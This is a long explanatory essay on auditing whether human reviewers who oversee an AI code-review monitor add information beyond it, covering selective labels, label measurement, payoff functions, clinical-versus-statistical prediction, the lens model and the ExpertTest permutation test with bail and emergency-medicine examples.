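A rejected change never goes live, so the log usually doesn't show whether it would have failed. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) named this problem and illustrates it with bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering it while consulting for a lender. The repayment record showed who was right when the AI would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, but there was no record when the officer had refused a loan that the AI would have approved.

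Estimating the missing outcomes from accepted cases with similar recorded features can hide what the reviewer knows beyond those features. In the three-impression example, the reviewer accepted 225 of the changes that the monitor did not flag, and 7% of those were faulty. She rejected another 275 unflagged changes, of which 49% were faulty. An auditor who filled in the missing outcomes from the accepted changes would assume 7% for both groups and conclude that her decisions carried no information beyond the flag.

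The estimate goes wrong because it assumes that outcomes are *missing at random*, meaning that among cases with the same recorded features, the decision is unrelated to the outcome. This amounts to assuming that the reviewer has no useful private information, which is what the audit is supposed to test. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact results under this assumption, but in general gives only ranges when the decision-maker may have seen information that wasn't recorded. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such information makes evaluations misleading.

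**Random follow-up** is the most direct remedy. The team picks a random sample of rejected changes and finds out whether they were faulty, perhaps by running them in a copy of the production system. By testing 100 of the 275 unflagged rejections, the team could estimate their fault rate to within roughly ten percentage points, which is enough to distinguish 49% from 7%. The sample has to be random because checking only the rejections that programmers had appealed would probably overstate the share of sound changes. A short test may also miss faults that take months to appear in live use, so the team should run the same test on a sample of accepted changes. For bail, follow-up would mean releasing people whom a judge had decided to detain, which is much harder to justify.

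A team can compare lenient and strict reviewers using outcomes it already has. Suppose it randomly assigns changes to two reviewers. Out of every 100, the lenient reviewer accepts 90, of which 8 are faulty, and the strict reviewer accepts 70, of which 3 are faulty. The lenient reviewer's 10 rejections could include anywhere from 0 to 10 faulty changes, so each 100 changes contain between 8 and 18 faulty ones. The strict reviewer's 30 rejections must therefore include between 5 and 15 faulty changes, a rate of 17% to 50%. Only 4% of the changes she accepted were faulty, so, sampling error aside, her decisions are informative. Repeating the calculation separately for flagged and unflagged changes would help show whether she knows more than the monitor.

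*The Selective Labels Problem* uses the same variation in a method called *contraction*, which compares an algorithm with human decision-makers. The method starts with the cases that the most lenient person accepted, whose outcomes are known. The algorithm rejects the riskiest of these until its overall acceptance rate matches that of a stricter person, and the auditor then compares the algorithm's failure rate with that person's.

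Both methods need reviewers who differ in strictness, and neither provides information about changes that every reviewer rejects. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that cases that humans find very easy to reject will never appear in the labelled data, so a model can only extrapolate to them. The comparison is also misleading if reviewers improve the code, because a lenient reviewer who suggests good fixes before accepting will make the original changes look safer than they were.

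**Bounds** require no extra outcomes, and for one important comparison they aren't even necessary. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that a trial with randomly assigned assistance can reveal exactly how much the assistance changes the expected loss, sampling error aside, although the total loss in each group remains unknown. Let a missed fault cost 1 and a wrongful rejection cost ℓ. Then:

Loss with AI − loss without AI = [P(accept and faulty, with AI) − P(accept and faulty, without AI)] − ℓ × [P(accept and sound, with AI) − P(accept and sound, without AI)]

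Every term on the right concerns accepted changes, whose outcomes the auditor can see. This works because random assignment gives both groups the same share of sound changes on average. If reviewers with the monitor accept more sound changes, they must wrongly reject fewer by the same amount.

Suppose there are 1,000 changes in each group. Without the monitor, reviewers accept 740 sound changes and 60 faulty ones. With it, they accept 750 sound changes and 40 faulty ones. The monitor has prevented 20 missed faults and 10 wrongful rejections, or 30 errors in total. We can calculate this even though nobody knows which of the rejected changes were faulty.

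The same method doesn't work for the monitor acting alone, because the trial had no group in which the monitor alone decided which changes went live. D'Amour explains that data from one group of human decisions can only place the difference in loss between human and AI within a range of width (1 + ℓ) × P(human rejects and AI accepts). A change that the human rejects and the AI accepts counts against the AI if it is faulty and against the human if it is sound. If 5% of changes fall into this category and both kinds of error have a loss of 1, the range is 10 percentage points wide. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the range by combining outcomes from both groups in the trial.

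Even wide bounds on missing outcomes can be enough to compare two decision-makers. In Dane County, the tool was usually harsher than the judge when they disagreed, so the outcomes of most disagreements were observed. Ben-Michael and colleagues could therefore conclude that the tool alone made more errors than the judge in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime. Rambachan uses bounds on missing outcomes to test whether judges make systematic mistakes.

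I expect random follow-up to be the best choice for most code review teams, since examining a rejected change takes fairly little effort and carries little risk.

 Where follow-up is impossible, the choice between the other two depends mainly on whether the team has randomised its reviewers or its AI assistance.

### What the outcome label measures

Even when every case has an outcome label, the label may not measure the state, because it is often another person's judgment. Fogliato and colleagues counted a finding as present if at least half of 10 to 13 radiologists had reported it. Agreement among those radiologists was 0.44 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

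When engineers label changes as faulty after review, preferences they share with the reviewers can look like reviewer knowledge. Suppose both groups dislike long functions. The reviewers' decisions will predict the labels better than the monitor does, even if long functions never cause a fault. The problem is worse if the engineers can see the original decision, because they may defer to it. An auditor can check for this by hiding the decision from the people who label a sample of changes, and by comparing their labels with more objective evidence, such as production incidents.

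The question labellers are asked also matters. *Judging facts, judging norms* describes systems that help judge what ought to happen but rely on factual labels. In code review, "Does this change contain a defect?" and "Should the team have rejected it?" can have different answers, because a team may reasonably accept a minor defect. If the state is whether the change is faulty, labellers need to answer the first question.

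Other labels are proxies, measurable stand-ins for the state. They are especially problematic when the decision affects the measurement. In *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) reanalysed data on a medical care programme that used patients' costs as a proxy for their medical need. Among patients not enrolled in the programme, the proxy wrongly indicated need in 37% of patients without medical need and missed it in 39% of patients with medical need. Among enrolled patients, the figures were 64% and 13%. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that enrolled patients received closer supervision, which raised their costs regardless of their need.

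Those error rates are enough to make uninformed decisions look expert. Suppose 20% of patients truly have high need, both inside and outside the programme, so the enrolment decisions contain no information about need. The proxy would still indicate high need for 0.87 × 20% + 0.64 × 80% = 69% of enrolled patients, against 0.61 × 20% + 0.37 × 80% = 42% of the others. An auditor would conclude that whoever enrolled them was good at recognising need. The same could happen in code review if engineers watch some changes more closely after release because the reviewer expressed doubts, and so find more of the faults in those changes.

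Guerdan and colleagues correct for label errors using separate error rates for each decision. But their correction assumes that no unrecorded factor influences both the decision and the outcome, which rules out the private information the auditor is looking for. A safer approach is to check a random sample of labels with a more reliable method, separately for accepted and rejected changes.

Decisions can also change the state. If a reviewer spots a fault, asks for a fix and then accepts the corrected version, the log may contain only an accepted change that caused no problems, so her most useful work will look like a routine approval. The auditor should define the state as whether the change as first submitted would have caused a fault if merged, and keep that version for testing.

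### What reviewers are trying to achieve

Good judgment can also look bad when the reviewer and the auditor have different payoff functions. If the reviewer considers a missed fault ten times as bad as a wrongful rejection, she should reject whenever she puts the chance of a fault above 1 in 11. An auditor who scores her by accuracy will call her overcautious, even though she may have judged every change correctly.

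Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that an experiment can show flaws in people's decisions only if it gives participants enough information to work out the best decision in principle. They found 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that drew conclusions about such flaws, but only 10 met this standard in at least one experimental condition.

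Participants need to know the possible states, the available decisions and the payoff function. They also need enough information to work out the probability of each state. For reviewers, that includes the overall fault rate as well as how often the monitor flags faulty and sound changes. With the monitor in the earlier examples, a flagged change has a 70% chance of being faulty if half of all changes are, but a chance of under 5% if only 2% are. An experimenter might fill half the test set with faulty changes without saying so. If reviewers assumed the lower fault rate they see at work, they would accept many flagged changes, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that they distrust AI.

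When a task is fully specified, Hullman and colleagues can separate a few possible causes of poor performance. The participant may have started with the wrong base rate, missed information on the screen, drawn the wrong conclusion from it, or made a decision that didn't fit her beliefs. She may also have misunderstood the instructions, which no analysis of her decisions can entirely rule out.

Hullman and colleagues also recommend paying participants by the same rule that the researchers use to judge them, unless participants report probabilities under a rule that rewards honesty. Guo and colleagues did not fully follow this advice in the house-price experiment, because they based the bonus on squared error in dollars but reported the improvement from AI in terms of percentage error. A $30,000 error reduces the bonus by the same amount whether the house is worth $100,000 or $300,000, but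 it counts three times as much in the reported results for the cheaper house.

Reviewers at work rarely have an explicit payoff function. A team could give them one by stating how bad each kind of error is, or by setting a threshold such as "reject if the chance of a fault is above 10%". Decisions in existing logs were made without such guidance, so the auditor should at least ask reviewers what they were trying to avoid and repeat the analysis under several plausible payoff functions.

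### What to record

For each change, the log should contain:

- the reviewer's decision before seeing the AI's output, preferably with a probability, and her final decision
- everything the AI showed her and when, as well as any output the team hid from her
- the reviewer, the queue, the date, and how the team assigned the change and any AI assistance
- the version she first read, and any fixes she requested
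- the outcome, who or what determined it, and whether they knew her decision
- for a rejected change, whether the team followed it up and how likely it was to be selected
- the payoff function, fault rate and instructions that the team gave her

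## Comparing the overseer with a statistical rule

The simplest way to audit a reviewer is to compare her score with a formula's on the same changes. Psychologists were making this comparison by the 1940s, usually with psychiatrists or counsellors in place of the reviewer. They call a prediction *clinical* if a person weighs the evidence in her head, and *actuarial* if it comes from a fixed rule, such as a weighted sum of test scores. The comparison is fair only if the auditor tests the formula on cases that were not used to set its weights and scores both sides with the same payoff function.

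### The record since 1954

*Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), by the psychologist Paul Meehl, reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians with statistical rules on questions such as who would break parole or recover from a psychosis. The clinicians clearly won in at most one of them. *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) drew on nearly 100 studies and reported that statistical rules equalled or beat clinicians in almost all of them. *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies of health and behaviour, found that statistical rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the rules clearly won in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%, with the rest close to a tie.

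Many of these clinicians had more information than the formula used. Sarbin (1943) compared counsellors with a formula at predicting the grades of new university students. The formula used only high-school rank and one aptitude test. The counsellors also had other tests and an interview, yet they did worse than the formula for men and about equally well for women. Sawyer (1966) reviewed further studies in which clinicians had extra evidence, such as interviews, and again found no advantage for the clinicians. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview. The extra information may still have been useful, but the clinicians may have lost more accuracy by weighing the test scores badly than they gained from the interview.

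People can be useful even when a statistical rule predicts better than they do. Wittman (1941) compared how well hospital staff and a rating scale predicted psychiatric patients' responses to shock therapy. The scale did much better, even though a staff meeting also rated the outcomes, which probably favored the staff's predictions. But many of the "facts" that went into the scale were fairly vague impressions of the kind psychiatrists routinely formed. The psychiatrists observed patients well enough for the scale to work, but the scale was better at combining their observations.

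### Broken legs

Meehl himself supplied the classic argument for using private information. If a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. Broken legs are too rare to estimate a weight for them from past data, but they are easy to recognise and leave little doubt about the outcome. The undocumented billing job is a similar case. A reviewer who remembers it should reject a change that breaks it, however low the monitor's score.

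Dawes, Faust and Meehl accept that such cases exist, but they reply that people find too many of them. When clinicians are free to overrule a formula, they overturn more correct conclusions than incorrect ones. They might do better if they overruled it less often, but nobody had adequately tested this by 1989.

The reviewer from the earlier example, who knows the answer for certain in one change out of ten and follows hunches in a fifth of the rest, has this problem. Out of 1,000 changes, she overrides the monitor 120 times. Thirty overrides come from something she knows, and all 30 are right. The other 90 come from hunches, and only 27 of them are right because the monitor is right 70% of the time. She fixes 57 of the monitor's errors and adds 63 of her own, so she scores 0.694, compared with 0.70 for the monitor.

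A quarter of her overrides are genuine broken legs, slightly less than the two in seven she would need to break even. In general, if the monitor is right with probability *a* and the other overrides are made at random, the share of genuine ones has to be at least (*a* − 0.5)/*a*. For a monitor that is right 95% of the time, this is 47%. So a reviewer whose overrides improved on an old monitor could easily make a better one worse, even if what she knows and how she works stay the same.

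Her overrides are still informative, because the monitor is wrong on 47.5% of the changes where she overrides it and 27.6% of the others. But 47.5% is less than half, so an auditor who has only the flag and her decision, and wants to be right as often as possible, should always follow the flag. By that measure her decisions add nothing, although her knowledge could raise accuracy to 0.73. They would add something under a different payoff function, for example if missing a fault were twice as bad as wrongly rejecting a sound change. The team should then reject any change with more than a one in three chance of being faulty, which would include the unflagged changes she rejects.

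If she also recorded why she overrode the monitor, the team could probably separate most of the 30 from the 90. Somebody can check a specific reason like "this breaks the nightly billing job", but usually can't check a vague one like "this looks risky".

### A model of the reviewer

An auditor can also compare a person with a formula that imitates her. Psychologists call this *judgemental bootstrapping*, which is unrelated to bootstrapping in statistics. The auditor fits a linear regression that predicts the person's judgments from the recorded features of each case, then uses the regression's predictions in place of the judgments. An auditor could build this model even if nobody knows which rejected changes were faulty, but would need outcomes to check whether it does better than the person.

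Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, tested this on 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only the patients' profiles on a personality questionnaire. Goldberg modelled each psychologist with a weighted sum of 11 questionnaire scales and compared both with the patients' actual diagnoses. 86% of the models were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. The models' correlation with the diagnoses averaged 0.31, compared with 0.28 for the psychologists. When Goldberg built each model from only a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, 72% of the models were still more accurate. A simple formula that added three of the scales and subtracted two others had a correlation of 0.44, higher than the best psychologist's 0.39.

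Dawes (1971) found the same in *A Case Study of Graduate Admissions*. An admissions committee's ratings of applicants correlated at 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings of those who enrolled. A model of the committee's ratings correlated at 0.25 with the same faculty ratings.

A linear model of a person's judgments can be more accurate than the person. Goldberg's explanation is that people get bored, tired and distracted, so they judge identical cases differently on different days. The model applies the person's average policy every time. This removes the random variation, but it also removes anything valid that the person did outside the linear policy, including any use of private information. If the model is more accurate, removing the random variation helped more than losing the valid judgments hurt.

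A model that beats the person it was built from doesn't show that the person's policy was especially good, however. In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, Dawes (1979) argues that linear models beat clinical intuition even when their weights are far from optimal. On Goldberg's data, models with random weights, constrained only to have the right signs, scored about 0.30, almost as high as the models of the psychologists. A model also reproduces any mistake the person makes consistently. If a reviewer wrongly believes that long functions cause faults, her model will also rate long functions as more likely to be faulty.

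### The lens model equation

Psychologists have an exact formula for how much a person gains from consistency and loses by giving up everything outside the linear policy. It comes from the lens model, in which a person sees an outcome only indirectly, through a set of recorded features called cues. The analyst fits one linear regression that predicts the outcome from the cues and another that predicts the person's judgment from the same cues. The correlation *r* between judgment and outcome is then:

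r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

*Re* is the correlation between the outcome and its regression prediction, so it measures how predictable the outcome is from the cues. *Rs* is the same measure for the person's judgments. *G* is the correlation between the two sets of predictions, and is high when the person gives the cues roughly the same relative weights as they have in the regression for the outcome. *C* is the correlation between the two sets of residuals, the parts of the outcome and the judgment that the regressions do not predict.

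Take the reviewer with the hunches again, with the monitor's flag as the only cue. When half of changes are faulty and she rejects half of them, a correlation is twice the corresponding rate of agreement, minus one. The flag is right 70% of the time, so Re = 0.40. She agrees with the flag on 88% of changes, so Rs = 0.76. With only one cue, which she uses in the right direction, G = 1. The residuals have a correlation of 0.141. So:

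r = 1 × 0.40 × 0.76 + 0.141 × 0.917 × 0.650 = 0.304 + 0.084 = 0.388

This corresponds to her accuracy of 0.694. A model of her decisions would be perfectly consistent, so Rs would equal 1 and the second term would drop out, leaving G·Re = 0.40. The model gains 0.096 from consistency and loses 0.084 because it leaves out some of what she knows, for a net gain of only 0.012.

The table compares her with Goldberg's typical psychologist and with a composite that Goldberg made by averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient. The figures for the typical psychologist are averages over all 29, so they don't multiply out exactly.

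| | Code reviewer | Typical psychologist | Composite of 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G, match between the two policies | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Re, predictability of the outcome | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Rs, predictability of the judgments | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| C, agreement of the residuals | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| r, accuracy of the person or group | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| G·Re, accuracy of the model | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

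The average of several people's judgments is more accurate than a linear model of that average. Averaging cancels much of the random variation but keeps the valid judgments that a linear model can't represent. A team with several reviewers could check for shared knowledge by having a few of them judge the same sample of changes independently. If their average is more accurate than a linear model of it, they probably share some knowledge that the model misses.

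### Reading C as private information

C is an early measure of private information. If the reviewer knows about the billing job and the cues don't include it, she will reject some changes that look safe, and those changes will turn out faulty more often than the formula predicts. Her residuals then correlate positively with the outcome's, so C is positive. If her departures from the formula are random, C is zero, apart from sampling error. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, a meta-analysis, calls C an "unmodeled knowledge component".

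In statistical terms, C is a partial correlation: the correlation between judgment and outcome that remains after a linear adjustment for the cues. This leads to a simple formula for how much the judgment could add. The best linear combination of cues and judgment has a correlation with the outcome of

√( Re² + C²·(1 − Re²) )

For Goldberg's typical psychologist, this is 0.465, compared with 0.46 for the cues alone. For the code reviewer it is 0.42, compared with 0.40.

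C also depends on how noisy the person's decisions are. If the reviewer stopped following hunches and otherwise copied the flag, her knowledge would be the same but C would nearly double, to 0.27. A low C can therefore mean that she knows little, or that she knows something but her decisions are noisy.

The working paper *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected lens model results from 259 task environments in 78 papers. The average C was only 0.05. Models of the judges correlated with the outcome at 0.64 on average, compared with 0.55 for the judges themselves. The published version (2008) covers a slightly different set of 249 environments from 86 papers.

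The low average is weak evidence that people rarely have private information, because most of the studies gave them little chance to have any. More than 200 of the environments came from laboratory experiments, where the experimenter typically supplied all the cues. Many papers didn't report C at all, and Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero in those cases. C was higher where private information was more plausible. It averaged 0.13 when people had to find or assess the cues themselves, compared with 0.03 when the experimenter supplied them. It averaged 0.17 for experts, compared with 0.03 for novices. Even a C of 0.17 adds little on average. Re averaged 0.74 in the studies with experts, and the formula above then gives a combined correlation of about 0.75.

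C can also be positive when the person has no private information, because it measures agreement outside a *linear* model of the cues. Suppose the log records both date formats from the earlier example, the one the change writes and the one the billing job expects. A linear regression on the two formats predicts nothing, so Re = 0. A reviewer who compares the formats is always right. Her decisions are equally unpredictable from a linear model, so Rs = 0 and C = 1, the highest possible value. But everything she used is in the log, and one line of code could make the same decisions.

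The psychologists in Goldberg's study saw only the questionnaire profiles, so their average C of 0.08 is more likely to reflect combinations of scales that a weighted sum can't capture than knowledge of the patients. An auditor can reduce this problem by replacing the linear regression with a more flexible model. If C shrinks towards zero, the reviewer was making good use of recorded features. If it doesn't, private information becomes more likely, though an even better model might explain the rest.

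Another useful check is to show the reviewer some of the same changes again after she has forgotten them. The regression could fail to predict her because of noise, private information or a nonlinear use of the cues, but only noise would make her judge the same change differently the second time. If her repeated judgments have a correlation of 0.80, about 20% of the variation in them is noise. With Rs = 0.77, the regression explains 59%. The remaining 21% is systematic and worth asking her about, though it may not reflect valid judgment, since she might have a consistent but baseless dislike of one programmer's style. Goldberg reports that in many clinical tasks, linear models predicted judges about as well as the judges' own reliability allowed, which left little systematic variation to explain.

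### Judges and a model of judges

The best-known modern comparison concerns bail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used records of more than 750,000 defendants in New York City to train a machine learning model that predicts who will fail to appear in court if released. The model's inputs were the defendant's age, current charges and criminal record. The judges had that information and also saw the defendant and heard the lawyers.

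In simulations, detaining the defendants the model rated riskiest would have cut missed court appearances by up to 24.7% without increasing detentions, or cut detentions by up to 41.9% without increasing missed appearances. The judges released almost half of the defendants the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released failed to appear.

These headline figures rely on estimating the missing outcomes of detained defendants from those of released defendants with similar records. As with rejected code changes, this can hide what the judges knew. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore also used contraction, which relies only on observed outcomes, and the model still did better than the stricter judges. They also found that the additional defendants whom strict judges detain come from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than only from the next riskiest after those whom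 lenient judges detain.

Kleinberg and colleagues then applied bootstrapping by training a second model to predict the judges' decisions from the recorded features. They simulated a rule that released the defendants whom this model predicted judges were most likely to release. The rule did better than the judges, though not as well as the model trained on outcomes. They concluded that whatever made judges depart from their usual policy, such as their mood or the defendant's appearance, was a source of noise rather than private information.

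Judges may have private information even when a model of them outperforms them. The result shows only that the noise the model leaves out hurts their decisions more than any private information helps. The code reviewer has private information, for example, and a model of her still outperforms her. Both the bail result and the code example are consistent with people having a good reason to depart from the model's prediction in a few cases and wrongly thinking they have one in many others.

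The result also depends on how good the rule is. In Ben-Michael and colleagues' bail trial, the simple formula did worse than the judge. A judge who looks expert compared with a crude formula may look erratic once a good model replaces that formula, so an auditor should repeat the comparison whenever the team replaces its monitor.

### What a lower score means for the human check

If the payoff function is right and the reviewer reliably scores below the monitor on a fair sample of changes, the team would make better decisions on average by following the monitor than by giving her the final say as she now uses it. This finding is serious, and research since Meehl suggests that auditors should expect it fairly often. It is a good reason to limit her overrides, for example by requiring a specific reason that a colleague can check.

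An overseer's judgments can still be worth collecting when a statistical rule is more accurate than she is. Alur and colleagues studied emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score was arguably more accurate than the doctors, but their decisions contained information, missing from the score's inputs, about which patients needed to be in hospital.

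An average can also hide a group of cases in which the person is especially useful. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) found that algorithms often did better than radiologists overall in a chest X-ray task, but that the radiologists' judgment could improve the algorithms' predictions for nearly 30% of patients. A hospital could identify these patients in advance, ask for a radiologist's opinion on them, and rely on the algorithm for the rest.

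A reviewer who scores higher than the formula does not necessarily have private information either. The reviewer who compares date formats uses only what is in the log, yet is right every time and beats any linear formula. Whichever scores higher, comparing their averages does not show whether the reviewer's decisions still help to predict faults among changes that look the same to the formula, which is what the auditor most needs to know.

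## Testing whether decisions carry information the AI lacks

An auditor can check directly whether a reviewer's decisions help to predict faults among changes that look the same on record. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur and colleagues turn this check into a statistical test called ExpertTest. The auditor tries to refute a null hypothesis: among cases with the same recorded features, the decision and the outcome are independent. With d for the decision, ω for the state and X for the recorded features:

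H₀: d ⊥ ω | X

In code review, this means that among changes with the same features, those the reviewer rejects are no more likely to be faulty than those she accepts. That will be true if she knows nothing useful beyond the features, or if what she knows doesn't affect her decisions. If it is false, her decisions probably contain information that no algorithm limited to those features could supply. The auditor can test this without building an algorithm to compare her with.

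### How ExpertTest works

Take two changes with identical features, one faulty and one sound, and suppose the reviewer accepted one and rejected the other. If she rejected the faulty one, swapping her two decisions would add two errors. If she rejected the sound one, swapping them would remove two errors. Without private information, she was equally likely to get the pair right or wrong. ExpertTest applies this reasoning to many pairs at once:

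1. Pair the two cases with the most similar features, then the next two, and so on until there are L pairs. No case appears in more than one pair.
2. Compute the loss from the actual decisions, such as the number of errors.
3. Toss a coin for each pair and, if it lands heads, swap the two decisions. Leave the features and outcomes as they are, and compute the loss again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, for example K = 1,000.
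5. Work out the share of these shuffled datasets that have a lower loss than the real one, breaking ties at random.

That share is approximately the p-value. If the reviewer has no private information, her real decisions are like one more shuffle, so their loss is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. If the real loss is lower than almost all the shuffled ones, luck is an unlikely explanation.

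With yes-or-no decisions and outcomes, a swap changes the loss only if both the decisions and the outcomes in the pair differ. The auditor therefore only has to count these informative pairs and how many of them the reviewer got right. A swap in an informative pair always adds one missed fault and one wrongful rejection, or removes one of each, so the result is the same however the auditor weighs the two kinds of error. This is useful when nobody has written down a payoff function.

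The test can detect the knowledge of the reviewer who sometimes follows hunches, even though her accuracy of 0.694 is slightly below the monitor's 0.70. If the auditor takes 1,000 changes she reviewed and pairs those with the same monitor flag, on average she will have rejected a faulty change and accepted a sound one in about 36 of the 500 pairs, and done the reverse in about 15. These are the informative pairs, and coin tosses would do that well on them roughly once in 400 attempts. A reviewer who copied the flag would have no informative pairs, because she would make the same decision on both changes in every pair. One who overrode the flag only on hunches would get about as many informative pairs wrong as right.

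Alur and colleagues assume that the auditor knows every outcome. Each informative pair contains a rejected change, so a code review team would have to follow up on a random sample of rejections before running the test.

### Why the pairs must be close

Suppose the auditor pairs a change scored 20 for risk with one scored 60. A reviewer who knows only the scores is more likely to reject the second change, which is also more likely to be faulty. Swapping her decisions will usually make them worse, and the auditor will wrongly credit her with private information.

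Alur and colleagues prove a limit on how often this kind of false alarm can happen. If the auditor rejects the null hypothesis whenever the share from step 5 is at most α, then:

P(false alarm) ≤ α + [1 − (1 − ε)^L] + 1/(K + 1)

The last term comes from using a limited number of shuffles, and is 0.001 with 1,000 of them. The middle term accounts for imperfect matches. Flipping a fair coin in step 3 assumes that, without private information, the two decisions in a pair were equally likely to fall either way round. ε is the largest gap, across all the pairs, between that 50% and the true probability. If every pair matches exactly, ε is zero and the middle term disappears.

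Small mismatches can add up. With 100 pairs, an ε of 0.001 raises the limit on the false alarm rate by 9.5 percentage points, and an ε of 0.01 raises it by 63. The actual rate may be much lower than the limit, but it can also be very high. Alur and colleagues simulated an expert who added up three recorded features, with some random error. The test should have given a false alarm about 5% of the time, but it gave one in every run when they forced all 500 cases into pairs.

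The auditor therefore has to choose L carefully. More pairs make real knowledge easier to detect, but the closest matches are used first, so later pairs are less alike. Many features also make close matches rare. For continuous features, the theory's bound on the distance between paired cases shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of cases and d the number of features. With nine features, halving that bound takes about 512 times as many cases. The auditor should also match on the reviewer and the queue, because how a team assigns cases can make uninformed decisions look informed.

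### Emergency doctors and a bleeding score

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. A doctor decided whether to admit each patient or send them home. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard formula for such patients, rates their risk from 0 to 23 using nine inputs, including blood pressure, pulse, haemoglobin and liver disease.

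The researchers treated admission as a prediction of an adverse outcome, which they defined as needing an urgent procedure in hospital to stop the bleeding, dying within 30 days, or going home and returning to hospital with bleeding within 30 days. About 42% of patients had an adverse outcome. Sensitivity is the share of these patients who were admitted, and specificity is the share of the other patients who were sent home.

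| Rule for admission | Share admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| Score above 0 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Score above 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| Score above 7 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

The most accurate threshold on the score had an accuracy of 0.79, compared with 0.55 for the doctors. But using that threshold would have sent home 27% of the patients who had an adverse outcome, which no emergency department would accept. The doctors were evidently trying to avoid missing any of these patients. At the same sensitivity of 0.99, they sent home slightly more of the patients who could safely leave than they would have using the score.

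Alur and colleagues then formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine inputs. In 42 pairs, the doctors had admitted the patient with the adverse outcome and sent the other home, so swapping their decisions would have raised the loss. In 2 pairs, swapping would have lowered it. If swapping were equally likely to raise or lower the loss in each of these 44 pairs, a split at least this favourable to the doctors would occur about once in 18 billion trials. The published p-value is only "below 0.001" because a test with 1,000 shuffles can't produce a smaller one.

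The doctors' decisions thus carried information that was not in the nine inputs. One plausible source is whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but aren't counted in the score. The formula also simplifies some measurements, for example by grouping blood pressure into a few levels, so a doctor could have gained an advantage just by reading the exact number. When Alur and colleagues matched patients on the exact measurements, the split in the closest 1,000 pairs was 36 to 6. Most of those pairs were very close, though none was identical, so exact readings probably don't explain the whole result.

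This doesn't show that the information was missing from every possible record. A model given the patient's full history and the nurses' notes might also have the information about the blood thinners. Similarly, in code review, if the auditor matches changes on size, files touched and test results, a positive result is weak evidence that the reviewer has information that a monitor reading the code lacks. Matching on the monitor's score would show whether the reviewer's decisions add information to that score. Even then, she may have noticed something in the code that the monitor also received but failed to use.

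The evidence also comes from only 44 informative pairs out of 1,000. Each of those pairs includes a patient the doctors sent home, and they sent home just 14% of patients, so the result mostly concerns patients who could realistically have gone home.

A tiny p-value also doesn't mean that the information improves predictions much. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) used the same patients to measure how much the doctors' decisions improved predictions of the outcome. They sorted patients into seven risk groups and predicted the average outcome in each, with a mean squared error of 0.1442 on 724 patients held back for testing. Including the doctors' decisions reduced the error to 0.1362, an improvement the researchers could not distinguish from chance. The decisions seemed to help more in some groups than in others. They could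 not help in the highest-risk group, because the doctors admitted everyone in it.

### When the decision affects the outcome

The most serious doubt about the bleeding study concerns its definition of an adverse outcome, which includes having an urgent procedure in hospital. Only admitted patients can have one. If some of the patients who do would have recovered at home without it, admission will look like a correct prediction even when the doctor had no extra information.

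Suppose doctors tossed a coin to decide which of two identical patients to admit, specialists performed a procedure on 30% of admitted patients, and 10% of patients sent home came back. Then 27% of pairs with one patient admitted and one sent home would count in the doctors' favour, and 7% would count against them. The ratio would be almost four to one even though the doctors used no knowledge to decide. With the same procedure rate, coin tosses would produce the actual ratio of 42 to 2 only if 2% of the patients sent home came back.

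Alur and colleagues reply that a separate specialist usually decides on the procedure after the patient is admitted, so the emergency doctor can't make the prediction come true by ordering one. The researchers can also see when a patient who went home later returned. They think these facts substantially reduce the problem. They also excluded procedures that only looked for the source of the bleeding.

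This reply helps but leaves a gap, because the specialist sees only the patients whom the emergency doctor admits. If a patient goes home and the bleeding stops, the study counts this as a correct discharge, even if a specialist would have treated them in hospital. The researchers could also see returns only to the same hospital system, although it is the dominant one in its region. A ratio of 42 to 2 probably reflects some real knowledge, but the study can't show how much.

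The problem is worse when a decision is meant to change the outcome. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) adapted ExpertTest to study academic advisers at Georgia State University, who could see an algorithm's warnings about students at risk. They prove that if an adviser's action and a student's later outcome are related after accounting for the recorded features, then either the action changes the outcome for some students, or the adviser chose it using information that isn't in the record, or both. They also prove that the features, actions and outcomes alone can't establish that an adviser used such information to choose an action that helped, because advisers with and without this expertise can produce exactly the same data.

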